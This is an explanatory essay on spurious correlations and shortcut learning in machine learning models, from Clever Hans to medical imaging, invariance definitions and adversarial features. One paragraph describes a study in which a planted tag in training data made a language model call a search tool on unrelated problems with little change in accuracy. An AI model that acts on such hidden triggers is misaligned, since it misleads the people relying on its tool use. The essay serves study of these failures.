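# Hidden and spurious correlations in machine learning models, and what they mean for high-stakes decisions

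## How a model can be right for a reason nobody intended

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Given enough chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses, or enough aerial photographs with the vehicles marked, it can learn to identify the disease or the vehicle in new pictures, often very accurately. Nobody specifies which parts of the picture should count. The model can pick up anything in the examples that helps to predict the right answer, including a spurious correlation, which is a link that holds only by accident in those examples. A model that relies on one can do well in every test its makers run and then fail in another hospital or over another landscape, often with no outward sign that anything has changed. Researchers have found this problem in medical imaging, military target recognition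 and language models.

### One classifier, from training to test

An image classifier is a model that takes in a picture and names its category. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that shows the problem on a small scale. The classifier's examples came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs of people, trains, cars, horses and other things. Each photograph has a label, such as "horse", which is the answer the model should give.

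The model itself is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. This one had an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, which boils a picture down to statistics about its small patches and then weighs those statistics to get a score for each category. Training is the process of setting the weights. A procedure compares the model's scores with the labels, measures the error and moves the parameters in whatever direction makes the error smaller. In symbols, if x_i is a photograph, y_i its label, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, training looks for a θ that makes

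(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

small over the n training photographs. The expression contains pictures, labels and a penalty. It contains nothing about manes or legs.

A cue is anything in the input that the model's output depends on. Ideally, a model would label an image "horse" because of the animal's shape, but a rider or a wooden hurdle in the background also predicts the label fairly well. The training penalty for a right answer is equally low whichever cue the model used.

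A model with enough parameters might simply memorise its training pictures, so developers set some labelled pictures aside before training and score the model on those in a held-out test. The Fisher vector classifier did very well on this test for horses and several other categories, as did a neural network that Lapuschkin and his co-authors had adapted to the same photographs.

The researchers then computed which pixels in individual pictures had contributed most to the answer. For the neural network, these pixels showed the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, most were in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which was distinctive of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed it because people rarely check ten thousand photographs one by one.

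A map of pixels is only a hint, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari turned the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". (The neural network was not blameless either. For aeroplanes it turned out to use the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.)

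### Why the held-out test missed the tag

Developers usually split their data at random, which is why the held-out test doesn't reveal the model's reliance on the tag here. If a fifth of all horse pictures have the tag, then about a fifth of those in the test set have it too. Suppose the test set contains 200 horse pictures, 40 of them tagged. On those 40, a rule that detects the tag and a rule that recognises horses both give "horse", and both count as correct.

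The point is general. Take any two decision rules f and g. Their accuracies on a given kind of data can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they give different answers:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If the two rules almost never give different answers on pictures from one source, no test on pictures from that source will tell them apart. A larger test doesn't help, because ten times as many photographs would bring ten times as many tagged horses and probably still no tagged Ferrari. The held-out test detects memorisation, as intended, but not reliance on a cue that the training and test pictures share.

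*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but will "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". Of all the rules a model could follow, some fit the training data, and some of those also do well on an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses held-out data generated by the same process and sampled by the same procedure as the training data. Both shortcuts and the intended solution pass this test, but only the intended solution keeps working when the data change.

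The change in the data is a distribution shift. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs with each label, and a shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test deliberately uses data with such a difference. A shift can be hard to notice in practice. One way to detect one, which Geirhos and colleagues mention, is to train a second classifier to tell the old data from the new. If it succeeds, the two differ.

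Their own demonstration trains a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, using a dataset built to leave no doubt about the answer. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the category. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the same work, adds that this is unsurprising, because shape and position were equally good solutions to the problem the network was given.

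The evidence suggests that larger models trained on far more varied data still rely on the backgrounds of pictures. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, by using image-editing software to place objects from 33 categories against 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, hardly at all for some categories and by more than 50 points for others, though some of the drop may come from the editing rather than the new backgrounds. On ordinary photographs, the paper attributes only about 9% of the model's errors to the background. The two results are compatible because ordinary photographs usually show an object in front of its usual background. A model that relies on the background will therefore mostly be right, and a count of errors leaves out those correct answers.

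Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers collected questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong, kept 124 kinds of error that they could trace to a spurious correlation, and built 1,364 multiple-choice questions around them. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right. Because the questions were based on known failures, this score is a poor measure of how often such errors occur in normal use, but it does show that different models fail in the same places. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may still rely on the background when the object is absent or unclear. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), reliance on spurious correlations is also widespread in models that learn from unlabelled data, and many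 current systems build on models of that kind.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field, including remedies, and its preprint calls mitigation "a complex and unsolved problem". Many remedies require someone to identify the spurious cue in advance. Most benchmarks check only for a few cues that researchers already know about, and nobody had listed the source tag among them.

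### Clever Hans

The survey's title refers to a horse called Clever Hans. Older names for the same problem include "dataset bias" and "the tank legend", after an often retold story about a neural network and some tanks, but the horse's case is better documented. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907) describes the investigation in detail. The main tests took place in October and November 1904.

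Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily, free of charge, in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read, spell, know the calendar and name musical notes. Professional trainers watched for months and found no signal. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks. People were most impressed that Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away.

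Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, began by mixing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For the sums, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the total. The results showed that Hans needed something from the people around him, so Pfungst put large blinders on him to find out whether he was seeing it.

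| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct with the cue removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading number cards (questioner knows the number or not) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers (questioners know the sum or not) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Large blinders (horse sees the questioner or not) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Pfungst now saw that von Osten bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

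Von Osten did not know that he was giving the signal. Stumpf, who wrote the book's introduction, describes von Osten's genuine surprise, and his rage at the horse, when the horse failed the first tests with blinders. Stumpf may have misjudged him. Better evidence is that other questioners made the same movement without being taught it, which would be very odd if it were a secret trick.

Closer watching had not solved the case. Even after the solution was public, Stumpf reports, spectators who knew what kind of movement to expect came back from the courtyard saying the explanation was wrong. Stumpf himself had expected some sort of whisper, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed. Pfungst did find the head movement by eye, but only after he had learned from changes in the conditions which sense to investigate and whom to watch.

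The change also has to remove the cue. Strangers who know the answer move their heads too, so replacing von Osten with strangers left the cue intact, even though it looked like a severe test. An early set of blinders was too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, nobody could say whether the horse had peered round the edge, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans could answer with his eyes covered. Testing the PASCAL classifier on new horse photographs with the same source tag would also have left its cue in place.

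### Three separate questions

People discussing cases like these often treat three separate questions as one: whether the correlation will still hold where people use the model, whether people can perceive the cue, and whether anyone intended the model to rely on it.

Whether a cue is reliable, whether people can see it, and whether anyone intended the model to use it are separate questions. The source tag was unreliable and unintended, but anybody who looked at the corner of the picture could see it. Von Osten's head movement was also unintended, and almost nobody could see it, yet it reliably indicated the right answer as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. An unreliable cue can also be both visible and intended. For example, a developer might deliberately give a pneumonia model the name of the hospital, because pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others,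 and then sell the model to a hospital where the old rates don't apply.

A cue that people cannot perceive may still be a good one. Geirhos and colleagues list image patterns "almost invisible to the human eye" as a possible source of shortcuts, but they also note that in medicine and safety-critical work the aim may be to do better than people. A model that does better may well be using something people miss. It is harder to say which rule counts as the intended one. That is, in their words, "in the eye of the beholder", and the network that sorted stars from moons could not infer it from its training pictures.

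Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Testing reliability requires data from other places and times, chosen so that the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the label. Testing whether people can perceive a cue requires experiments on people, preferably experts who are trying to find it. Establishing what the developers intended requires asking them and reading what they wrote before training began. A radiologist's inability to see what a model responds to is evidence about human eyesight, not about whether the model will work in the next hospital.

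## When a correlation counts as spurious

A spurious correlation holds only by accident in the training examples, but "by accident" can mean several things. Statisticians usually mean that neither thing causes the other, but most machine learning researchers mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails on new data. In others, the reason was that the cue was irrelevant to the task, that a person wouldn't use it, or that using it did harm. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on the definition used.

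### A thousand photographs of vehicles

Suppose a training set contains 500 photographs of tanks and 500 of trucks. Of the tanks, 475 stand on gravel and 25 on grass. Of the trucks, 475 stand on grass and 25 on gravel. A model could learn the rule "gravel means tank, grass means truck", which is right for 950 of the 1,000 pictures, or 95%. (The numbers are invented, but real radar images of military vehicles show the same pattern.)

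The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither property tells you anything about the other. Write A for the number of tanks on gravel, B for tanks on grass, C for trucks on gravel and D for trucks on grass. Then

φ = (AD − BC) / √((A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D))

Here the correlation is (475 × 475 − 25 × 25) / 250,000 = 0.9, which is very strong. We can apply the same rule in two other places, again with 500 tanks and 500 trucks in each.

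| Place of use | Tanks on gravel / grass | Trucks on gravel / grass | φ | Accuracy of the gravel rule | Its worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like the training data | 475 / 25 | 25 / 475 | 0.9 | 95% | 0% |
| Terrain evenly mixed | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Pattern reversed | 25 / 475 | 475 / 25 | −0.9 | 5% | 0% |

The last column gives the rule's accuracy on the combination of vehicle and ground where it is lowest. The rule misclassifies every tank on grass.

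A model that relies on the vehicle's shape and classifies 90% of every combination correctly would score 90% in all three places. A developer who tested both models on held-out pictures from the training source would still choose the gravel rule.

### Four definitions

Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if the cue does not cause the label and the label does not cause the cue. ("Label" here means the thing the label describes, such as the presence of a tank.) The link may be a coincidence, or a third factor may lie behind both. The usual test is to change one thing and see whether the other follows. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(c) means that somebody sets the cue to c instead of merely finding it that way. A correlation between a cue c and a label y is then spurious if

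P(y | c) ≠ P(y), while P(y | do(c)) = P(y) and P(c | do(y)) = P(c)

P(y) is the probability of the label among all cases, and P(y | c) is its probability among cases with the cue. The correlation between gravel and tanks is spurious because a tank moved from gravel to grass is still a tank, and replacing it with a truck doesn't change the ground.

The definition has to allow for causation in both directions. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on an X-ray, so a definition that accepted only causes of the disease would exclude the signs doctors use to recognise it. The practical difficulty, as Bell and Wang note, is that a training set is a fixed snapshot, and nobody can go back and change the scenes it was taken from.

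The stability definition avoids asking about causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They divide the data into environments, which are batches collected in different places, at different times or under different conditions. A set of cues is stable if, for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h of the cues,

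E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

Xᵉ and Yᵉ are the input and the label in environment e, Φ is the function that extracts the cues from the input, and E[...] is an average, which for a yes-or-no label is the proportion of yeses. The proportion of tanks among vehicles on gravel is 95%, 50% and 5% in the three places, so gravel is an unstable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual random split of the data destroys the information about how a correlation varies between sources.

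A correlation can be causal without being stable. In a small example from the same paper, a quantity X₁ has variance σ², which differs between environments. An outcome Y equals X₁ plus random noise of the same variance, and a third quantity X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in every environment. The best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies it by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when σ² is 20. The link between X₂ and Y passes the causal test because Y causes X₂, but it is unstable because the multiplier changes with σ². If the environments include every possible interference with the inputs, only the direct causes of the label remain stable. That would be far too strict for reading X-rays, so anyone using this definition has to decide which changes to consider.

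*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the training method Arjovsky and colleagues built on the definition works only if the spurious correlations differ between the training environments. If ten hospitals all use the same make of scanner for their sickest patients, the make of scanner will look like a stable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects a stable predictor that does worse in new environments. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes another measure, based on how much a model's sensitivity to each cue varies between environments. For linear models, this measure separates causal from spurious cues exactly if only the spurious cues shift.

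The group-based definition starts from the damage. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort cases into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. The vehicle photographs form four. For a model with parameters θ, the risk in group g is

R_g(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], averaged over the cases (x, y) in group g

where x, y and ℓ are the input, label and penalty, as before. The average risk and the worst-group risk are

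R_avg(θ) = Σ π_g R_g(θ) and R_max(θ) = max R_g(θ)

with the sum and the maximum taken over all groups, and π_g the share of cases in group g. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, risk is the same as error rate. The gravel rule then has an average risk of 0.05 on the training data and a worst-group risk of 1. A correlation is spurious, on this view, if relying on it gives a low average risk and a high worst-group risk.

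These formulas also explain the table, where the rule's accuracy in each group is the same in every place and only the shares π_g differ. Overall accuracy therefore can't fall below worst-group accuracy for any mixture of the same groups, as long as the distribution of cases within each group doesn't change.

Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard neural network's accuracy on new pictures averaged 97.3%, but was 60.0% in its worst group. In classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks were almost perfect in every group on the training pictures, so the problem appeared only on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to reduce the worst-group risk directly.

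A gap in accuracy between groups doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue, because one group may contain harder pictures. A model can also rely on a cue that barely changes its accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model that could search the web or run code, and attached a tag resembling a web-index entry to the factual questions in its training set. When they added the tag to school mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help, the share of problems on which the model searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so comparing only final answers would have shown almost no sign of the change.

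Someone also has to name the groups, which Sagawa and colleagues did using what they already knew about the spurious correlations. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that a model optimal for the listed groups can do worse on an omitted group than an ordinarily trained model would. This holds unless ordinary training already does as well as possible on the worst of the listed groups, and it doesn't mean that every omitted group suffers.

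Finally, a cue may count as spurious because the designer did not want the model to use it. Under this definition, a model has a spurious dependence if changing a cue the designer would not accept changes its output. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish. In ImageNet the correct label is "tench", and "angler" isn't an option, so researchers treat the person as irrelevant background. If the labels included "angler", the person would be part of the answer.

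This intention-based definition covers objections that have little to do with accuracy. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict abuse fairly reliably. A filter that relies on these mentions will also flag harmless posts by and about people in those groups. But a cue that the designer wanted, such as the hospital's name in a pneumonia model, can still fail.

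### Moonlight, weekend tests and asthma

Some correlations are very dependable even though they aren't causal. The phase of the moon affects both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, so the correlation between them is spurious under the causal definition. Yet Bell and Wang note that a model predicting tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. It would be odd to reject that model for making a tide table on a dark coast with clear skies. It would be useless next to a street lamp or under constant cloud, even though the moon and the tides would be unchanged.

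A non-causal cue can improve a model as long as conditions stay the same. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a class of regression models in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) illustrates it with simulated data on smoking and lung cancer. A model that used every available feature slightly outperformed one restricted to causal features when both made predictions for a similar population. But in a simulated clinical trial, where experimenters controlled who was exposed, the restricted model did better.

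Hospitals are a harder case because their routines leave traces in the data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, observe that a powerful model can learn what the weekend timing of a laboratory test implies. One hospital might run a certain blood test at weekends only when a patient seems to have a serious infection, so a weekend test there would be a good sign of infection. Another might use weekends to test people due for planned surgery on Monday, and postpone surgery for anyone who is infected. If a model from the first hospital were used at the second, it would give some of the healthiest patients the highest risk.

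The causal definition doesn't help here, because in both hospitals a patient's infection status influences whether the weekend test happens. Yet a weekend test suggests infection in one hospital and no infection in the other. And it isn't obvious that the first hospital should stop using the cue. Lasko and colleagues point out that radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why, and they see no reason for a model to ignore such information. They warn that removing everything that varies between hospitals could ruin a model, because that includes nearly everything in a medical record.

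The best-known case, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.) But a program that learned readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

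The pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because a model had learned this pattern would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The project's researchers decided against the neural networks because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned.

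Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on project data covering 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason.

The asthma correlation is not spurious under the causal definition, because asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes the treatment policy as a confounding factor, but a confounder in the strict sense influences both the cue and the outcome, and the policy doesn't cause asthma. The correlation could also be stable, since it would appear in every hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care. A comparison of groups would use the same records,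 which describe patients who received the usual care and can't show what would have happened to them at home. The intention-based definition does classify the correlation as spurious, but only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

Lasko and colleagues offer a better diagnosis, which is that the model correctly answered a different question. With x for the patient's recorded features, it estimated

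P(death | x) under usual hospital care

when the decision depended on

P(death | x, do(send home))

The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but they weren't for asthma patients. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls the first quantity the risk "under current care" and warns that a patient may look safe because similar patients received adequate treatment. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Lasko and colleagues regard this as a patch, and it is incomplete because records of hospital care don't show how much higher the curve should be for someone sent home.

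In the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get. The low risk that the model assigns to patients with asthma is correct for that use, even though the model, the patients and the correlation are unchanged.

### Spurious in relation to a use

These cases suggest that whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model is used and what decisions people will make with its output. A correlation is spurious for a given use if it holds in the training data but people can't rely on it in that use. The gravel correlation is spurious for sorting photographs from places with different terrain, but not for sorting more photographs from the same source.

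Even definitions that seem to describe the data alone depend on such a comparison. In the formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang and colleagues describe a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Gravel predicts a tank 95% of the time in the training photographs, so it can be non-predictive only outside them.

One objection is that this definition makes the word "spurious" too elastic. Bell and Wang, discussing stability, point out that if correlations had to hold under all possible conditions, all of them would be spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues even allow for environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. A critic could then condemn any model by inventing a strange enough environment, and a seller could defend any model by describing its intended use narrowly enough. The causal definition at least avoids this problem, because whether a correlation is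 spurious doesn't depend on who is judging it.

But "spurious" can depend on how a model is used without being vague. Whether a dose of medicine is safe depends on the patient, and doctors can still be wrong about it. Once someone has specified the terrain and the mix of vehicles, the accuracy of the gravel rule can be calculated. The term becomes vague when researchers don't specify the use. Bell and Wang found this to be common, with researchers asking for correlations that generalise but rarely saying to what. The remedy is to write down the conditions of use before testing, and not to let the seller do it alone. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and users, whose interests differ, should both help define the tests.

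The objection still partly applies when nobody can describe the conditions in advance. An army buying a tank detector may not know where it will fight next, so it can't establish that the gravel correlation is harmless, and a high score at home is no reason to assume it is. Knowledge of causes is most useful here, as evidence about where a correlation will last. We trust moonlight as a guide to the tides on an unfamiliar coast because we know what links them, and we know to check for cloud, which can block the moonlight without affecting the tides.

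## Cues that a model can use and people cannot perceive

An imperceptible cue is one that people, including experts, cannot detect by inspecting the input in the ordinary way, such as looking at an X-ray on a screen or reading a text from start to finish. A developer who suspects that a tank detector relies on gravel can count the photographs that show gravel, but nobody can check for an imperceptible cue this way. People can miss a cue for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply.

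A cue may be too faint for people to see. A computer stores the brightness of a pixel as a number, usually from 0 to 255, and changing each number by a few units barely changes how a photograph looks. A model receives the numbers, so the change can affect its answer.

It may be visible, but never attended to. Von Osten's head moved in full view of professional trainers who were watching for a signal.

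A cue may be spread over the whole input, so that no single part shows it. If an author uses "which" slightly more often than other people do, no sentence will look odd, but a count over a whole book could reveal the difference.

A cue may also affect only certain models. A list of numbers can change how one language model behaves because of that model's particular parameters, but it means nothing to a person and has little or no effect on a model from another family.

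A cue can be reliable even if people cannot perceive it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier models that predicted a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors don't ordinarily determine sex this way. The cue is probably anatomical, and if so, it should work just as well in other clinics.

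| | Reliable | Unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can perceive it | The cloudy patch that pneumonia causes on an X-ray | Gravel under a tank |
| People cannot perceive it | Whatever distinguishes men's from women's retinas in a photograph | Slight differences in file compression that happen to match the categories |

When people can perceive a cue, they can at least consider whether it is related to what the model is predicting. We know why pneumonia clouds an X-ray and why gravel has nothing to do with tanks. If people can't perceive the cue and know only that the model predicts well, they can't tell from the pictures whether it has found something like the retinal cue or something like the compression.

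### Faint patterns in ordinary photographs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, too slightly for people to notice, to make a model misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations work because they change faint patterns that really do help predict the category, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as glitches.

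Their definitions make this precise for a task with two categories, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is a function that assigns a number to each picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it is correlated with the category, so that for some ρ > 0

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it stays correlated even after an adversary has made the worst small change δ from a permitted set Δ, so that for some γ > 0

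E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the minimum taken over δ in Δ

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the category in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to a picture can cancel or reverse the feature.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. They then altered each training picture very slightly until this classifier assigned it to a different category, and changed the label to match. In one version the new category was always the next on the list, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people was labelled "frog". They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

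The classifier got 43.7% right, according to the figure that *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) quotes from the paper. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier that had learned from visible shapes would have done much worse than that, because it would have called every dog a frog. This classifier could only have learned the correct categories from the faint alterations.

Nakkiran replied that some other adversarial examples contain no such patterns and result from quirks of a single classifier. He constructed alterations that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the usual way. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the classifier trained on the relabelled images got 2.5% of normal photographs right, compared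 with 23.7% with the usual alterations. It had mostly learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all of the patterns were useful, and that their argument needs only some of them to be. This seems right, and the two experiments are consistent, since the alterations that fool many classifiers are the ones that a new classifier can learn from. Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to dismiss. He considers it vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that someone could construct such a feature by combining a robust feature with a useless one. Their case therefore rests more on the experiment than on the definition.

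Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained models on them by several methods, including three that don't need labels. They then compared each model's accuracy with that of a model trained by the same method on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust features preserved at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features preserved as little as 31%. Li and colleagues regard the non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. So a faint pattern can predict the category on new photographs and still be of little use to a model trained differently.

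Some of these patterns may also be linked to features people recognise, even though they seem meaningless by themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns of this kind from patterns that are only artefacts of the dataset.

### Race in X-rays

Ilyas and colleagues added the faint patterns to their training pictures, but Gichoya and colleagues found that unaltered medical images also contain information that radiologists don't know how to see. Earlier studies had shown that models diagnosing disease from chest X-rays were less accurate for some racial groups, even when the X-ray was their only input. One possible explanation was that the models could detect a patient's race.

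The researchers trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, which covered about 209,000 American patients. They tested each network on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two. The AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was between 0.91 and 0.99 for the X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The tests on other collections are important because a network that had learned only one hospital's practices should have done much worse on them.

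The researchers then looked for a simpler explanation. Racial groups differ on average in build, bone density and how often they have certain diseases, and a network could have used any of these as a stand-in for race.

| What the model had to go on | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 at most |
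| X-rays of patients with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.96 and 0.94 in two collections |
| X-rays, after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |

None of the suspected stand-ins predicts race nearly as well as the networks that saw the images. The AUC of 0.75 in the last row is far above chance, but it is also a large drop. Disease may account for part of the original result, though balancing a dataset can also mean discarding much of it, which tends to make a network worse. The cue wasn't simply the scanner, because networks trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital site still predicted race well.

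Next, Gichoya and colleagues degraded the images to find out where the information was. They used low-pass filters, which blur an image by removing fine detail, and high-pass filters, which remove the broad light and dark areas and leave only fine texture. The networks' performance did not drop much until the images were quite blurred. The networks also performed well on high-pass filtered images that the researchers, some of them radiologists, could no longer recognize as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance.

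Cropping didn't locate the cue either. The researchers divided each image into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a network did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. When they covered the areas marked by saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show what influenced a model's output, the AUC was still at least 0.67. The information seems to be spread across most of the image, in both coarse and fine detail, and nobody has been able to say what it is.

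The paper bases its claim that people can't perceive race from an X-ray on a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists", not on a test of radiologists who were trying to do it. The belief is plausible, since radiologists look at X-rays all day. But they had no reason to look for race, and experts can miss a cue that is in front of them, as the trainers who watched Clever Hans did.

Another group had earlier obtained a conflicting result, an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way that group reused an already trained network may have lowered its score, but they couldn't get the data to check. Their own result is much stronger because they used larger collections and their external tests succeeded.

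The experiment shows that X-rays contain information about race, but it doesn't by itself prove that a network trained to find pneumonia uses that information. Gichoya and colleagues infer that such networks do, based on gaps in accuracy that others had found, and they measured no new ones. If a network does use the information, a radiologist checking its diagnosis cannot tell. Developers couldn't easily remove the cue either, because no filter or crop that leaves a usable X-ray seems to eliminate it.

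### Compression and cameras

Some imperceptible cues are facts about the image file rather than, like race, about the patient. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to classify pictures or search for similar ones. Ideally, pictures that show similar things have similar embeddings.

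Ramos and colleagues tested whether the embeddings also contain information about how a picture was made. They saved ordinary photographs at one of six JPEG compression settings, all of fairly high quality, so the differences were hard to see. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the embedding alone. With the best encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. It could also identify how much a picture had been sharpened or resized. The researchers did not change the encoders, so the information must already have been in the embeddings.

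Cameras are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier might guess the make from the subject, such as a bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border in which the encoders could hardly recognise anything. They also used different photographers for training and testing. Random guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time. Using only the border, classifiers built on encoders trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, all identified the make more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, which is weak but better than chance.

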